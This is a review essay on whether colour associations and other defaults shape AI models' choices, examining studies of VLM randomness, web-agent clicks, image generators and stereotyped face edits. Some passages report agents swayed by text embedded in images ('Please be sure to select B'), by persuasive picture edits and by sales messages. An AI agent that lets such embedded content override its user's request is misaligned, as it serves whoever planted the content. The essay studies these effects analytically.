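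Some defaults look like habits learned from people. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked language models for random numbers and found a strong preference for 7, which it describes as a popular choice because of its cultural symbolism. When Zheng and colleagues asked for an integer from −10 to 10, most models favoured 3 and 7, positive or negative, and Claude gave the same number every time. A model asked for a random colour might likewise give people's most common answer. If that answer was "blue", the choice would reflect people's habits rather than red's link to danger.

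The reported RI scores for four-digit PINs, at least, need caution. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so 50 trials can't give an RI above ln 50 / ln 10,000, or about 0.42, even if every PIN is different. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report scores above 0.87 for most models and describe them as almost perfectly uniform, so they presumably divided by something other than ln 10,000. These scores can show only that the models seldom repeated a PIN.

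### The green star and the language of the prompt

The RandomBench result that looks most like a colour preference comes from an item about shapes. Kimi chose a green star in all 50 trials with a Chinese prompt and in 38 with an English one. Qwen chose it about 40 times in either language. Claude always chose a triangle in English, never chose it in French, and split its choices between the star and the triangle in Chinese.

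Kimi and Qwen may have chosen the green star because green is associated with safety, or because they favoured stars or the position where this one appeared. Swapping the shapes' colours would help separate these explanations, but Zheng and colleagues did not report doing so. The item also does not directly compare red with blue.

The language of the prompt changed models' choices even when the options had no obvious cultural meaning. In simulated coin tosses, GPT-5.1 answered "heads" 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Gemini always gave the same answer in Chinese but split its answers evenly in Spanish. The effect of language is therefore not necessarily cultural, though culture could contribute to it. Chinese participants in the 30-nation survey linked red with joy more often than with anger, so a prompt in Chinese might make a model more willing to choose red.

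The prompt's language didn't affect all the models in the same way. With pictures, Claude was much more random in Chinese than in English, while Kimi was much less random. Translating a prompt may change the probability of every reply, including "heads". If a model's choice of colour changed with the language, researchers would need to check that its neutral choices didn't change just as much before attributing the change to colour symbolism.

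### A blurred rose, a favourite position and a mood

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models would favour an option because of a slight visual difference. They showed four identical roses in a row and applied a 1% blur to the edge of one, too little for people to notice without a deliberate comparison. The blurred rose was third in the row:

| Model | Third rose chosen, English | Other common choice, English | Third rose chosen, Chinese | Other common choice, Chinese |
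|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | none | 50 | none |
| Grok 4 Fast | 36 | none | 25 | second (21) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | second (18) | 32 | second (15) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28 | second (22) | 25 | second (21) |
| GPT-5.1 | 25 | first (15) | under 10 | fourth (27) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | second (37) | 26 | second (24) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | under 10 | second (41) | under 10 | second (29) |

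(Each count is out of 50, and "other common choice" means the most frequent other choice made at least ten times.)

The blur may have influenced the choices, as Zheng and colleagues conclude, but they report results only for a blurred rose in third place, and most of the choices were for the two middle roses. On a separate text item with four empty options, most models preferred option C. A habit of choosing the third option could therefore explain much of Claude's result even if the blur had no effect. Moving the blur to another rose, or removing it, would provide the missing comparison.

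The same problem could easily arise with red and blue buttons, because the models strongly preferred certain positions. When asked to choose an arrow direction at random, they tended to choose right or up, whether the arrows formed a cross, a row or a square. They also favoured the upper of several drawers and the higher of two balloons. Several models favoured a particular place even among identical slips of paper.

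The preferred position varied. On a three-by-three grid with one black cell in the top-left corner, Zheng and colleagues report that every model favoured the central region in both languages, but their counts don't fit this well. In Chinese, Grok chose the black corner cell 48 times out of 50 and Claude chose it 35 times. In English, Claude chose the middle-right cell 49 times. Researchers therefore can't correct for position by subtracting one standard preference for the centre or the right, and need to check each model separately in the language of the experiment.

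A model can also favour an option because of its label. When Greek letters replaced the letters A to D on one item, Claude chose gamma in 86% of trials and Grok did so in 72%. If an experimenter labels a blue button "gamma" and a red one "alpha", a preference for the label could look like a preference for the colour.

Models also differed in which visual features affected them. GPT-5.1 spread its choices fairly widely on the blurred roses but almost always chose the same option on an item where brightness differed. The difference in brightness between a typical red and a typical blue could therefore affect some models more than others.

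Twelve items tested emotions, eight with pictures and four with text. Most models had a consistent preference, but some favoured positive emotions while others favoured negative or neutral ones. So even if every model associated blue with calm and red with threat, some might choose the blue button and others the red.

### Were the options really equivalent?

Zheng and colleagues removed cultural associations, culturally sensitive terms and descriptive adjectives from the items to avoid giving models a reason to prefer one option. This makes sense for a test of randomness, but it makes RandomBench a poor test of colour symbolism, which is largely a set of cultural associations. The remaining preferences must have other causes unless the filtering missed some colour meanings, and the design provides no way to identify any that it missed. The results therefore show that models have defaults,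 but not that colour symbolism produces them.

Some of the items don't seem to offer equivalent options. One labelled an option "Recommended", and every model overwhelmingly chose it. Another included an option marked "Only 1 left", which most models preferred. These labels give information that would matter in ordinary life, so a model that uses them is behaving much as a shopper might, even if it is ignoring the request to choose at random. A better item offered a "90% success rate" and a "10% failure rate", which describe the same odds. Every model except Qwen in English overwhelmingly chose the "90% success rate". That is good evidence that presentation alone can change a supposedly random choice, although this item varied only the wording, not colour.

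Zheng and colleagues also claim that what models see consistently overrides textual instructions, but in one of their own examples the models almost always followed a written word over a drawing. They showed seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and asked them to name the animal. Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials in both languages. Grok did so in Chinese but answered "cat" 12 times in English. The question also had a correct answer, so it doesn't measure random choice.

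Another item showed four buttons and the sentence "Please be sure to select B", while the prompt asked for a random choice. Most models usually chose B. In English, Kimi avoided B and twice wrote that the request for a random choice took priority, but it didn't choose evenly among the other buttons. The two items suggest that writing inside a picture strongly influences models' choices, whether it conflicts with the drawing or with the prompt. If so, the word on a button may affect a model's choice more than the button's colour does.

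### Choosing the best without a criterion

In "Visual Persuasion", Cherep and colleagues asked VLMs to choose the better of two pictures without saying what would make it better. For example, they told a model that it was a travel agent, showed it two hotels and asked which it would recommend. With an image generator, they had already made some of the pictures more attractive, and they used the choices to infer what the models liked. They describe this in terms of a hidden score, or utility, *U*:

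$$P(\text{choose } a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(a)-U(b))}}$$

The difference in utility equals the log-odds of choosing *a*. If two pictures have the same utility, the model chooses each half the time. If the utility of *a* is higher by 1, the model chooses *a* about 73% of the time. Utility summarizes the model's choices, but it doesn't show why the model prefers a picture or that it has a feeling about it.

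Cherep and colleagues started with 100 pictures each of products, houses, job candidates and hotels. They first edited each picture without changing its subject, then used several methods to improve the edits. In the most successful method, a judging model compared two edited versions in both orders and explained what the loser lacked. Another model used this feedback to write new editing instructions for the losing version. This process ran for up to 30 rounds and could stop early once the votes were nearly even.

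Finally, nine VLMs chose between pictures of different subjects, so that one hotel's original photograph might compete with an edited photograph of another hotel. The probabilities of choosing each version were:

| Who chose | Original | After one edit | After repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
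| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| People | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The other five models followed the same pattern. The human figures come from an experiment in which 64 people made 1,920 comparisons between versions of the pictures. Their choices changed about as much as the models' did, so attractive pictures influence people as well as VLMs.

Choosing the edited version can be reasonable. Some edits added a pool or an outdoor kitchen to a house, and Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such additions could make it a better choice. For job candidates, a common edit replaced casual clothes with a business suit, which is harder to defend as a reason to hire someone.

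To find out which changes mattered, Cherep and colleagues had models describe the differences between the original and final pictures and group them into themes. Some of the hotel themes involved colour, but two editing methods changed it in opposite ways. One favoured saturated colours such as ochre, emerald and navy, while the other replaced vivid colours with beige, grey and cream. VLMs chose the results of both methods more often than the originals.

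A follow-up experiment tested whether the themes worked together by giving the image generator a list of them to apply to pictures. In many cases, the models chose the resulting pictures more often than ones with a simple edit. But the themes ranged from lighting to extra guests, and "Visual Persuasion" does not compare red and blue versions of an otherwise identical option.

The web-page experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer because they changed one visual feature at a time. They gave four agents pages from five websites and asked for the "BEST" item, such as a laptop or a hotel. They altered only the first item on each page and ran each version 50 times. Seven background colours raised clicks on that item by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Enlarging the item from 0.8 to 1.5 times its original size raised clicks by 20 points.

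The effects of particular colours varied widely between agents:

| Agent | Original background | Most-clicked backgrounds | Backgrounds among the ten least-clicked versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36% | orange 50%, cyan 49%, blue 48% | none |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28% | green 77%, orange 66%, red 66% | purple 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | green 61%, purple 55%, yellow 49% | none |
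| UI-TARS-7B | 26% | blue 36% | pink 18% |

The purple background reduced GLM's clicks to 6% but raised those of OpenAI's agent to about 45%. If purple has a widely shared meaning, it didn't affect the two models in the same way. Blue and orange both drew many clicks from OpenAI's agent, and orange's result is hard to explain by an association with calmness.

Yu and colleagues favour contrast, the more obvious explanation, but their design can't rule out colour meaning because the backgrounds differed in brightness as well as hue. Some backgrounds also made the text harder to read. By the W3C formula, the purple was the darkest background in GLM's results, and dark text would have been less legible on it. That could explain GLM's low score on purple, but not the higher score OpenAI's agent got on the same shade.

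GLM's clicks may also be a poor measure of its preferences. When the item had a green background, GLM clicked it in 77% of trials but mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 40%. So in at least 37% of trials, it clicked an item it hadn't mentioned, unless the model that checked the reasoning missed some mentions. GLM had to give the coordinates of each click and, unlike UI-TARS, was not trained specifically to operate screens. The coloured block may have attracted clicks that GLM intended for another item.

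*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) found a link between colour meaning and VLMs' judgements, but for pictures with a stated message. Park and Kim asked VLMs whether each of 562 pictures persuasively supported its message. GPT-5 named three colours that each message would be expected to suggest, such as green for an environmental message. Pictures that the VLMs judged persuasive were 12 to 16 percentage points more likely, depending on the model, to have one of these as their main colour. The gap for people's judgements was similar, at 15 points.

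Park and Kim compared different pictures and did not recolour the same one, so their result is a correlation. A forest picture may suit an environmental message because it contains trees, and it will usually be green as well. The message also gave the models a criterion for choosing. The result is consistent with models using colour to judge whether a picture fits an idea, but it doesn't show that they would prefer green when given no idea to match.

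### What web agents and robots do with everyday requests

Many everyday requests leave a choice open without saying so. Someone who asks an agent to subscribe to a newspaper may not care which of several links it clicks. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested a request like this on a page with an "Order Now" strip at the bottom, a "Subscribe" link at the top and advertising banners at the sides. In 40 runs each, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked the bottom strip 29 times, GPT-4o 17 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 33 times. OpenAI's Operator used the top link in all 30 of its recorded clicks.

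The links differed in wording, position and the page's underlying code, so any of these could explain the preferences. Two side banners with identical code and suitable content allowed a stricter comparison. When each had its own button, the agent clicked the left one in every run that used a banner. *Machine-Readable Ads* attributes this to agents working through the page from top to bottom and left to right, and stopping at the first suitable option. An agent could therefore choose a red button on the left over a blue one on the right for reasons unrelated to colour.

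Some agents may not receive a button's colour. Operator works from what appears on the screen, but other agents rely on the page's code, where a button may be little more than a name and a link. Recolouring the button could change nothing that such an agent uses. An experiment on colour therefore has to confirm that the agent gets a picture of the page, or at least a description of its colours.

Robots face similar choices between physical objects. *Introspective Planning* (2024) includes requests with several acceptable answers, such as "Bring me a cola" when there is both a Coke and a Pepsi. It distinguishes these from requests such as "Bring me that soda", where the person has a particular one in mind, so the robot can choose wrongly and may need to ask.

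Asking a robot to fetch a cola when both Coke and Pepsi are available would be a poor test of whether colour affects its choice. Coke usually comes in red packaging and Pepsi in blue, but the brands also differ in taste, popularity and how often people write about them, and the robot's planner may receive only their names. If the robot always fetched the Pepsi, colour would be one of the less likely explanations.

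More recent robot experiments also don't test what colours mean to a model. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a real robot put a cup into either a left or a right bin. Some instructions were ambiguous, but the choice was between positions. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026), Xu, Lan and colleagues started from requests such as "I'm thirsty", for which a robot has to find a suitable object, such as a cup or a drink. This tests whether the robot understands what an object is for. If a red cup and a blue cup would both count as successes, the success rate can't show a preference between them.

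None of these agent or robot experiments isolates the effect of a colour's meaning. A suitable test would give a robot a request such as "bring me a cup" and a choice of two cups of the same make and similar brightness, one red and one blue, with their positions swapped between trials. The experimenters would also have to record which cup the robot brought, even though either would satisfy the request.

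## What do image generators add when a request leaves the appearance open?

A robot that fetches a cup chooses between cups that already have colours, but an image generator, which makes a picture from a written request (the prompt), has to supply the colours itself. The prompt "a dangerous room" doesn't mention a colour, yet the generator has to give every pixel a definite amount of red, green and blue, including the pixels that make up the walls.

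Every image request leaves some details open, however long it is. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022), written when these systems were new, lists lighting, colour and texture among the many details that any description of reasonable length omits. Some omitted details are "unmarked defaults", such as that people in a picture wear clothes. The paper warns that a model that fills in missing details may repeat social stereotypes.

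*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls these additions "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of a request for a wedding cake that always produces a tall, tiered, white one. The term is a little harsh, because the cake has to be some colour. The example is more useful as an illustration of a generator making the same choice every time.

### How a generator fills the gap

The most common kind of generator uses a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Making a new picture reverses the process:

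1. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors.
2. The program starts from pure random noise.
3. The network predicts which part of this is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes a little of it.
4. The program repeats the third step until a clear picture remains.

Different starting noise produces a different picture, so one prompt can give a range of results. If training worked perfectly, that range would match the training pictures with similar captions. For example, if 30% of the training pictures captioned as dangerous rooms were mainly red, about 30% of the generated rooms would be mainly red too.

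Some products also use a language model to rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) discusses rewriting as a way to increase variety, since it makes unstated details explicit. A red light in the picture could therefore come from the rewriting model's associations rather than the generator's.

### Why the range narrows

Generators usually exaggerate the prompt's influence, because otherwise their pictures often match it poorly. In the standard method, classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, with the prompt and without it. The program then moves further in the direction of the difference:

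$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Here ε is the predicted noise and *w* is the strength of the guidance. At *w* = 1 the program simply uses the prediction with the prompt. In an idealised version of the method, the probability of each picture *x* for a prompt *c* becomes:

$$p_w(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

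Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the ratio in brackets. Guidance therefore favours features that are distinctive of the prompt, even if they aren't the most common. Suppose that 10% of all room pictures are mainly red, but 30% of pictures of dangerous rooms are. Then 30% of the generated rooms are mainly red with *w* = 1, 62% with *w* = 2, and 86% with *w* = 3.

Real generators only approximate this formula, and measurements of everyday objects show a much milder effect. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, took captions for 30 kinds of object and removed the descriptive details, so that "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room". They generated pictures from these prompts and used a VLM to score how clearly each picture showed each possible attribute, such as "wooden" or "glass". Their measure of variety is:

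$$\mathrm{DIM}=1-\operatorname{mean}_a\left|\,\bar s(a)-\bar s(\text{other attributes})\,\right|$$

In this formula, *s̄*(*a*) is the average score for attribute *a*, and the second term is the average for its alternatives. A generator that showed all the attributes equally would score 1. Teotia and colleagues also measured how well each generator produced an attribute when the prompt did ask for it:

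| Generator | Parameters | Guidance strength | Variety by default | Success with explicit requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

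The first three rows are the best evidence about guidance because they differ only in guidance strength. Variety fell slightly as guidance rose. The larger generators' images also varied less by default, but those generators differ from the smaller ones in design and training as well as size.

A generator with a narrow default may still be able to draw other things. LDM2.1 showed little variety in the colour of refrigerators when the prompt didn't specify one, but it could produce other colours on request. The default therefore matters most to users who don't think to specify a colour, since those who do can usually get the one they want.

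To see where the defaults came from, Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a known set of captioned web images and scored those images in the same way. The scores for generated and training images correlated at 0.85, though the same VLM scored both sets, so its errors may have raised this figure. Among the exceptions, the generator mostly drew perched birds, even though flying birds were fairly common in the training images.

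Later training can narrow the range further. Teotia and colleagues attribute part of the general loss of variety to training on people's preferences, though they did not test this. For example, if six in ten people preferred a red version of the dangerous room to a grey one, a generator rewarded each time its image was preferred would get the most reward by making every room red.

Training an image generator to run faster can change its default colours, even if nobody intended it to. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared a reference generator with two accelerated versions, Turbo and LCM, on prompts such as "a photo of a helicopter", and had people sort the pictures into five colour groups. On the paper's measure of distance, Turbo's pictures differed from the reference generator's by 0.34 and LCM's by 0.26, compared with 0.16 between two halves of the reference generator's own pictures. Each picture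 looked plausible, but over many samples the colours were concentrated on fewer choices.

Generated pictures also seem less varied in colour than the pictures people find online. Wang, Webster and Joyce (2025), in *Color statistics of images created by generative AI*, analysed 8,400 images from three generators that are now old (DALL-E 2, DreamStudio and Adobe Firefly) and from Bing's image search. The average hues were similar, but the generated images stayed closer to the average, with a narrower spread of hue, lightness and colourfulness.

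### Which colours do emotion words produce?

*Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* (Alvarado, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements of what colours mean, which the measurements above don't cover. Alvarado generated the pictures in 2024, according to the study's preprint, *Color-emotion associations in text-to-image models*, using OpenArt-SDXL, a variant of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Each prompt either joined an emotion word to one of 20 subjects, as in "scared tree", or asked for an abstract picture of the emotion, and each produced four pictures.

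The first experiment used eight words and 672 pictures. The words covered every combination of high and low valence (how pleasant something is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much control it implies). Alvarado measured each picture's average colour on standard scales that approximate human vision. Lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a second scale runs from green to red. The reported coefficients imply these differences from the pictures for "bored":

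| Word | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Lightness | Redness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | high | low | low | +7.9 | +1.6 |
| Reliable | high | low | high | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Finalized | low | low | high | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Joking | high | high | low | −0.6 | +2.8 |
| Victorious | high | high | high | −8.6 | +4.4 |
| Beastly | low | high | high | −13.3 | +3.0 |
| Scared | low | high | low | −14.7 | +0.2 |

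The word "scared" made the pictures much darker but hardly any redder. The reddest pictures were for "victorious", a strongly positive word. In this generator, red seems to have gone with excitement and power, whether pleasant or unpleasant, much as it does in surveys of people.

The second experiment used 504 pictures and six emotions: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad and surprised. Angry pictures were about half a standard deviation redder than fearful ones and almost 0.9 standard deviations redder than sad ones. Disgusted pictures were as red as angry ones, so red wasn't specific to anger. Fearful pictures were the darkest, and sad ones were the least colourful.

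The prompts included neither "dangerous" nor "calm." Based on these results, a dangerous room should be dark but not red if it is like a scared or fearful one, and both dark and red if it is more like an angry or beastly one. The red room is a reasonable guess about what a generator will produce, but the closest measurements support a dark room more strongly.

Alvarado compared the results with earlier research on people rather than collecting new human ratings. The match is fairly good for fear, which participants in the 30-nation survey linked more with black than with red. It is also good for anger. *Towards Universal Visualisation of Emotional States for Information Systems* (2026) reports that people chose red most often for unpleasant emotions with high arousal and dominance, the combination that "beastly" represents. But they chose orange most often for joy, and the survey's strongest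 link with red was love, which Alvarado didn't test.

Alvarado found no consistent link between sadness and blue. The sad pictures scored lowest on the blue-to-yellow scale, significantly below those for every emotion except fear. But they were also the greyest, and a grey picture scores lower than a yellowish one even if it contains no blue. An average over the whole picture can't easily distinguish blue from grey, so counting blue pixels would be more informative.

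*AffectGAN* (2021), an older system for generating art, sorted every pixel into one of 15 colours. Pictures for "calmness" contained more blue than some of the others, but also a great deal of black, white and grey. Blue was not common overall, and appeared mostly in cityscapes and landscapes. Alvarado also links calm with lightness (the "serenity effect"), but the table shows that this link depends heavily on the word "soft". "Soft" describes light and colour as well as mood, so pale pictures are a literal reading of it. There is little direct evidence that generators paint calm things blue.

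The subject of the picture accounted for 38% of the variation in redness, and "water" gave the bluest pictures on average. Alvarado acknowledges that the faces in many pictures may also have influenced the results. An angry face can redden, so some of the red could be part of the expression rather than a symbolic choice of colour. *GenColor* (2025), which uses generated images to find suitable colours for designers, likewise treats colours as dependent on context, since a clear sky and a polluted one need different colours. A result for "angry" averaged over horses, houses and taxes may therefore be a poor guide to how a generator would colour a dangerous room.

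In *Evaluating the alignment of AI with human emotions*, 24 people rated how well 240 images from DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion v1 matched the emotions in the prompts. Such ratings can show that a picture conveys fear, but not whether its colours help. To test that, researchers would have to recolour the same picture and have people rate it again.

### Defaults that aren't about colour

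Newer generators fill in people and places in the same way. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave four generators, including Qwen-Image, neutral prompts of about nine words each. In its examples, all four drew politicians as men, gave a pub a Western look, and made a woman thin when the prompt said only that she was trying on a dress. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found strong defaults for gender, race and skin tone in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, but the defaults differed between the two models. Many generators apparently share some defaults, perhaps because they learn from similar web images, while other defaults depend on how a company trains its model.

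A default can also have nothing to do with the prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that two versions of Midjourney responded to unrelated prompts with nearly the same picture, a woman with a bird in place of a hat. A blue "calm room" would therefore be weak evidence that a generator associates blue with calm if it also made "a large room" blue.

Research on how image generators fill in unspecified details is only beginning. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies this using prompts that deliberately omit features such as clothing colour, background and time of day.

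### Drawing what a model won't say

Models sometimes produce pictures that reflect an association they decline to state in words. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed this with faces in *Physiognomy Revisited*. The 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing accepted the study, according to KhudaBukhsh's article *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical ‘gay,’ ‘straight’ or ‘criminal’*.

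Researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini about 150 computer-generated faces. Both models consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight. When asked to choose which of two people was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

The researchers then asked the models to edit 1,002 such faces. Each request combined one of four racial labels with "gay" or "straight" and included an instruction not to add people, flags or symbols. Each model received eight requests per face, or 8,016 in total. Within five attempts, Gemini produced an edited picture for all but five requests, and GPT did so for 76%. GPT refused more often when the request included "gay", and sometimes refused a request on one attempt but accepted it on another.

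Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones to find out whether the edits followed a pattern. The classifiers were right 83% to 84% of the time for Gemini's pictures and 87% to 88% for GPT's. When both sets came from the same kind of request, they were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Accuracy was still 85% after the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, so backgrounds don't explain the result. Among GPT pictures with fairly neutral expressions, accuracy was 72%, which suggests that expression explains part of it.

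The open model Qwen refused nothing, and classifiers separated its pictures about as well as the other models'. But when the researchers asked for thriller characters who would turn out to be innocent or to have a criminal record, classifiers told the two groups apart 87% of the time for GPT, 71% for Gemini and only 61% for Qwen. Accuracy was about 97% with an earlier version of the criminal-record request, but the models had been adding police placards and mugshot backgrounds. A generator may express an idea through props as readily as through a person's features, and it could similarly use warning signs to show that a room is dangerous.

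The stereotypes also appeared in text. GPT and Gemini wrote short character sketches from the edited pictures, using prompts that didn't mention the edits. The sketches included jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" pictures, and sports such as soccer more often for the "straight" ones. An association that one model adds to a picture can therefore influence what another model infers from it.

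The faces were synthetic, apart from a small check on 100 real ones, which GPT refused to edit 21% of the time and Gemini 3%. The bigger limitation is that the researchers explicitly asked for a stereotyped look. A model had to make "gay" and "straight" faces look different to follow the instruction, so the classifiers' success partly reflects the models doing as they were told. The request didn't specify which features to change, though, and the models chose them consistently. Alvarado's "angry tree" similarly specifies an emotion but not the colours. Neither study shows what a generator would add to "a person" or "a tree" when the request includes no stereotype or emotion.

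## Do these associations matter most in open-ended use?

A prompt for "a tree" gives an image generator almost no guidance about colour, and "choose one" gives a VLM no guidance about which button to press. It seems natural to expect colour associations to have the most influence in cases like these. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A clear instruction gives a model a strong reason to prefer one option.
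2. The pull of a colour association is weak by comparison, so it rarely changes the choice.
3. An open instruction gives no reason to prefer either option.
4. With nothing to outweigh it, the association decides.

The argument shows at most that open-ended instructions give colour a chance to influence a model's choice, not that colour associations matter most there. When an instruction gives no reason to prefer one option, a position, a label or a habit from training can decide the choice as easily as a colour can. For example, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions avoid the first, last and round values when choosing an arbitrary whole number. The same habit could plausibly affect how they break other ties, but the researchers tested only numbers.

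### A formula for the choice

The utility formula for choices between pictures can be adapted to include a colour association. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible replies. For two options, A and B, a simple version is:

$$P(A)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta u+b}{T}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

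The log-odds of choosing A are (Δ*u* + *b*)/*T*, where Δ*u* is how strongly the task favours A, *b* is how strongly the association favours A, and *T* is the sampling temperature. (In the button formula, *b* stood for everything except the association.)

With *T* = 1 and a modest pull of *b* = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Task's reason for A (Δ*u*) | P(A) without the association | P(A) with it | Change in percentage points |
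|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 |

The same pull changes about 12 choices in 100 when the task gives no reason to prefer either option, and fewer than 1 in 100 when it gives a strong one. This supports the argument, but it follows partly from the shape of the curve, which is steepest near even odds. Any weak influence, such as a preference for the left-hand button, would have its largest effect there. The formula also assumes that *b* stays the same whatever the instruction is, which only experiments can establish.

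The argument depends on the association being weak. Under the formula, a strong association changes the most choices when the task gives a moderate reason against A. With *b* = 4, the association raises the probability of A from 50% to 98% in a tie, a gain of 48 points. If the task favours B by 2, the association raises the probability of A from 12% to 88%, a gain of 76 points.

Lowering the temperature can strengthen an association's effect. In a tie with *b* = 0.5, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of A from 62% to 99%. A developer who does this to make a model more consistent could turn a slight preference into an almost fixed choice.

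### A strong lean can hide a pull

In Ong's prisoner's dilemma, swapping red and green reversed the direction of any colour effect. In the formula, the pull changes from −*b* to *b*, so the log-odds change by 2*b*/*T* whatever the value of Δ*u*. This makes it possible to compare models that had very different rates of defection to begin with. The log-odds, intervals and last column below are calculations from Ong's counts:

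| Model | Temperature | Observed change in defections (points) | Change in log-odds | Approximate 95% interval | Change if the model had been evenly balanced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 58.4 | 3.78 | 3.42 to 4.13 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 6.9 | 1.91 | 1.32 to 2.51 | 45 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.7 | 9.3 | 1.51 | 1.10 to 1.92 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.7 | 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 6 |
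| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.22 | −0.43 to 0.86 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (11B) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.25 | 2 |

The colours affected Gemini more than eight times as much as GPT-4o in percentage points, but only twice as much in log-odds. GPT-4o cooperated so consistently that even a sizeable effect in log-odds changed few of its choices. If it had been equally likely to cooperate or defect at the same temperature, the same change in log-odds would have raised its defection rate from 28% to 72%. Nobody has tested whether the effect would be that large in a task where GPT-4o has no strong preference.

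LLaMA is a counterexample to the last step of the argument. It defected in 58% of rounds with one colouring and 60% with the other, so it was close to indifferent and colour could have shifted its choices substantially. The interval rules out all but a small effect. Qwen was also near an even split and shifted only slightly. This suggests that colour affects an open choice only when the model has an association that bears on it. Claude's result is less informative because Claude defected so rarely that 1,000 rounds are too few to distinguish no effect from a moderate one.

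The different temperatures complicate these comparisons. Because a higher temperature shrinks the change in log-odds, Gemini and GPT-4o may have had stronger pulls than the table suggests. LLaMA's low temperature should have made any pull easier to see. Solving for *b* to correct for temperature gives about 2.5 for Gemini, 1.2 for GPT-4o, 0.5 for Pixtral and roughly 0.1 or less for the others. These estimates assume that the formula is right and that the temperature setting works the same way in every model.

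Pixtral's second test suggests that *b* can also change within one model. When Pixtral had no written explanation of the payoffs, the colour swap changed its defections by slightly fewer percentage points than before, but by about twice as much in log-odds (3.1 instead of 1.5). The colours may have influenced Pixtral more when the picture was its only source for the payoffs. The estimate is rough because it depends on four defections with one colouring.

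### Does the effect grow when the reasons disappear?

Ong's experiment compares different models in the same game, but the argument is about how the same model behaves when it has more or less reason to prefer one option. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) made this second kind of comparison with sales messages in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They asked 17 models to choose the better of two products in an online shop. The models read the pages' code and saw no pictures. In some trials, one product carried a message such as "This product is a best seller!"

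The researchers first used ordinary pairs, which could differ in rating and price. They then selected new pairs with equal ratings, and finally gave those same pairs equal prices. These are some of the estimated effects on the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points:

| Model | Message, ordinary pairs | Message, equal ratings | Message, equal ratings and prices | Viewed first, ordinary pairs | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
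|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 13.4 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 | −10.0 | −39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 | −2.0 | −47.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.7 |

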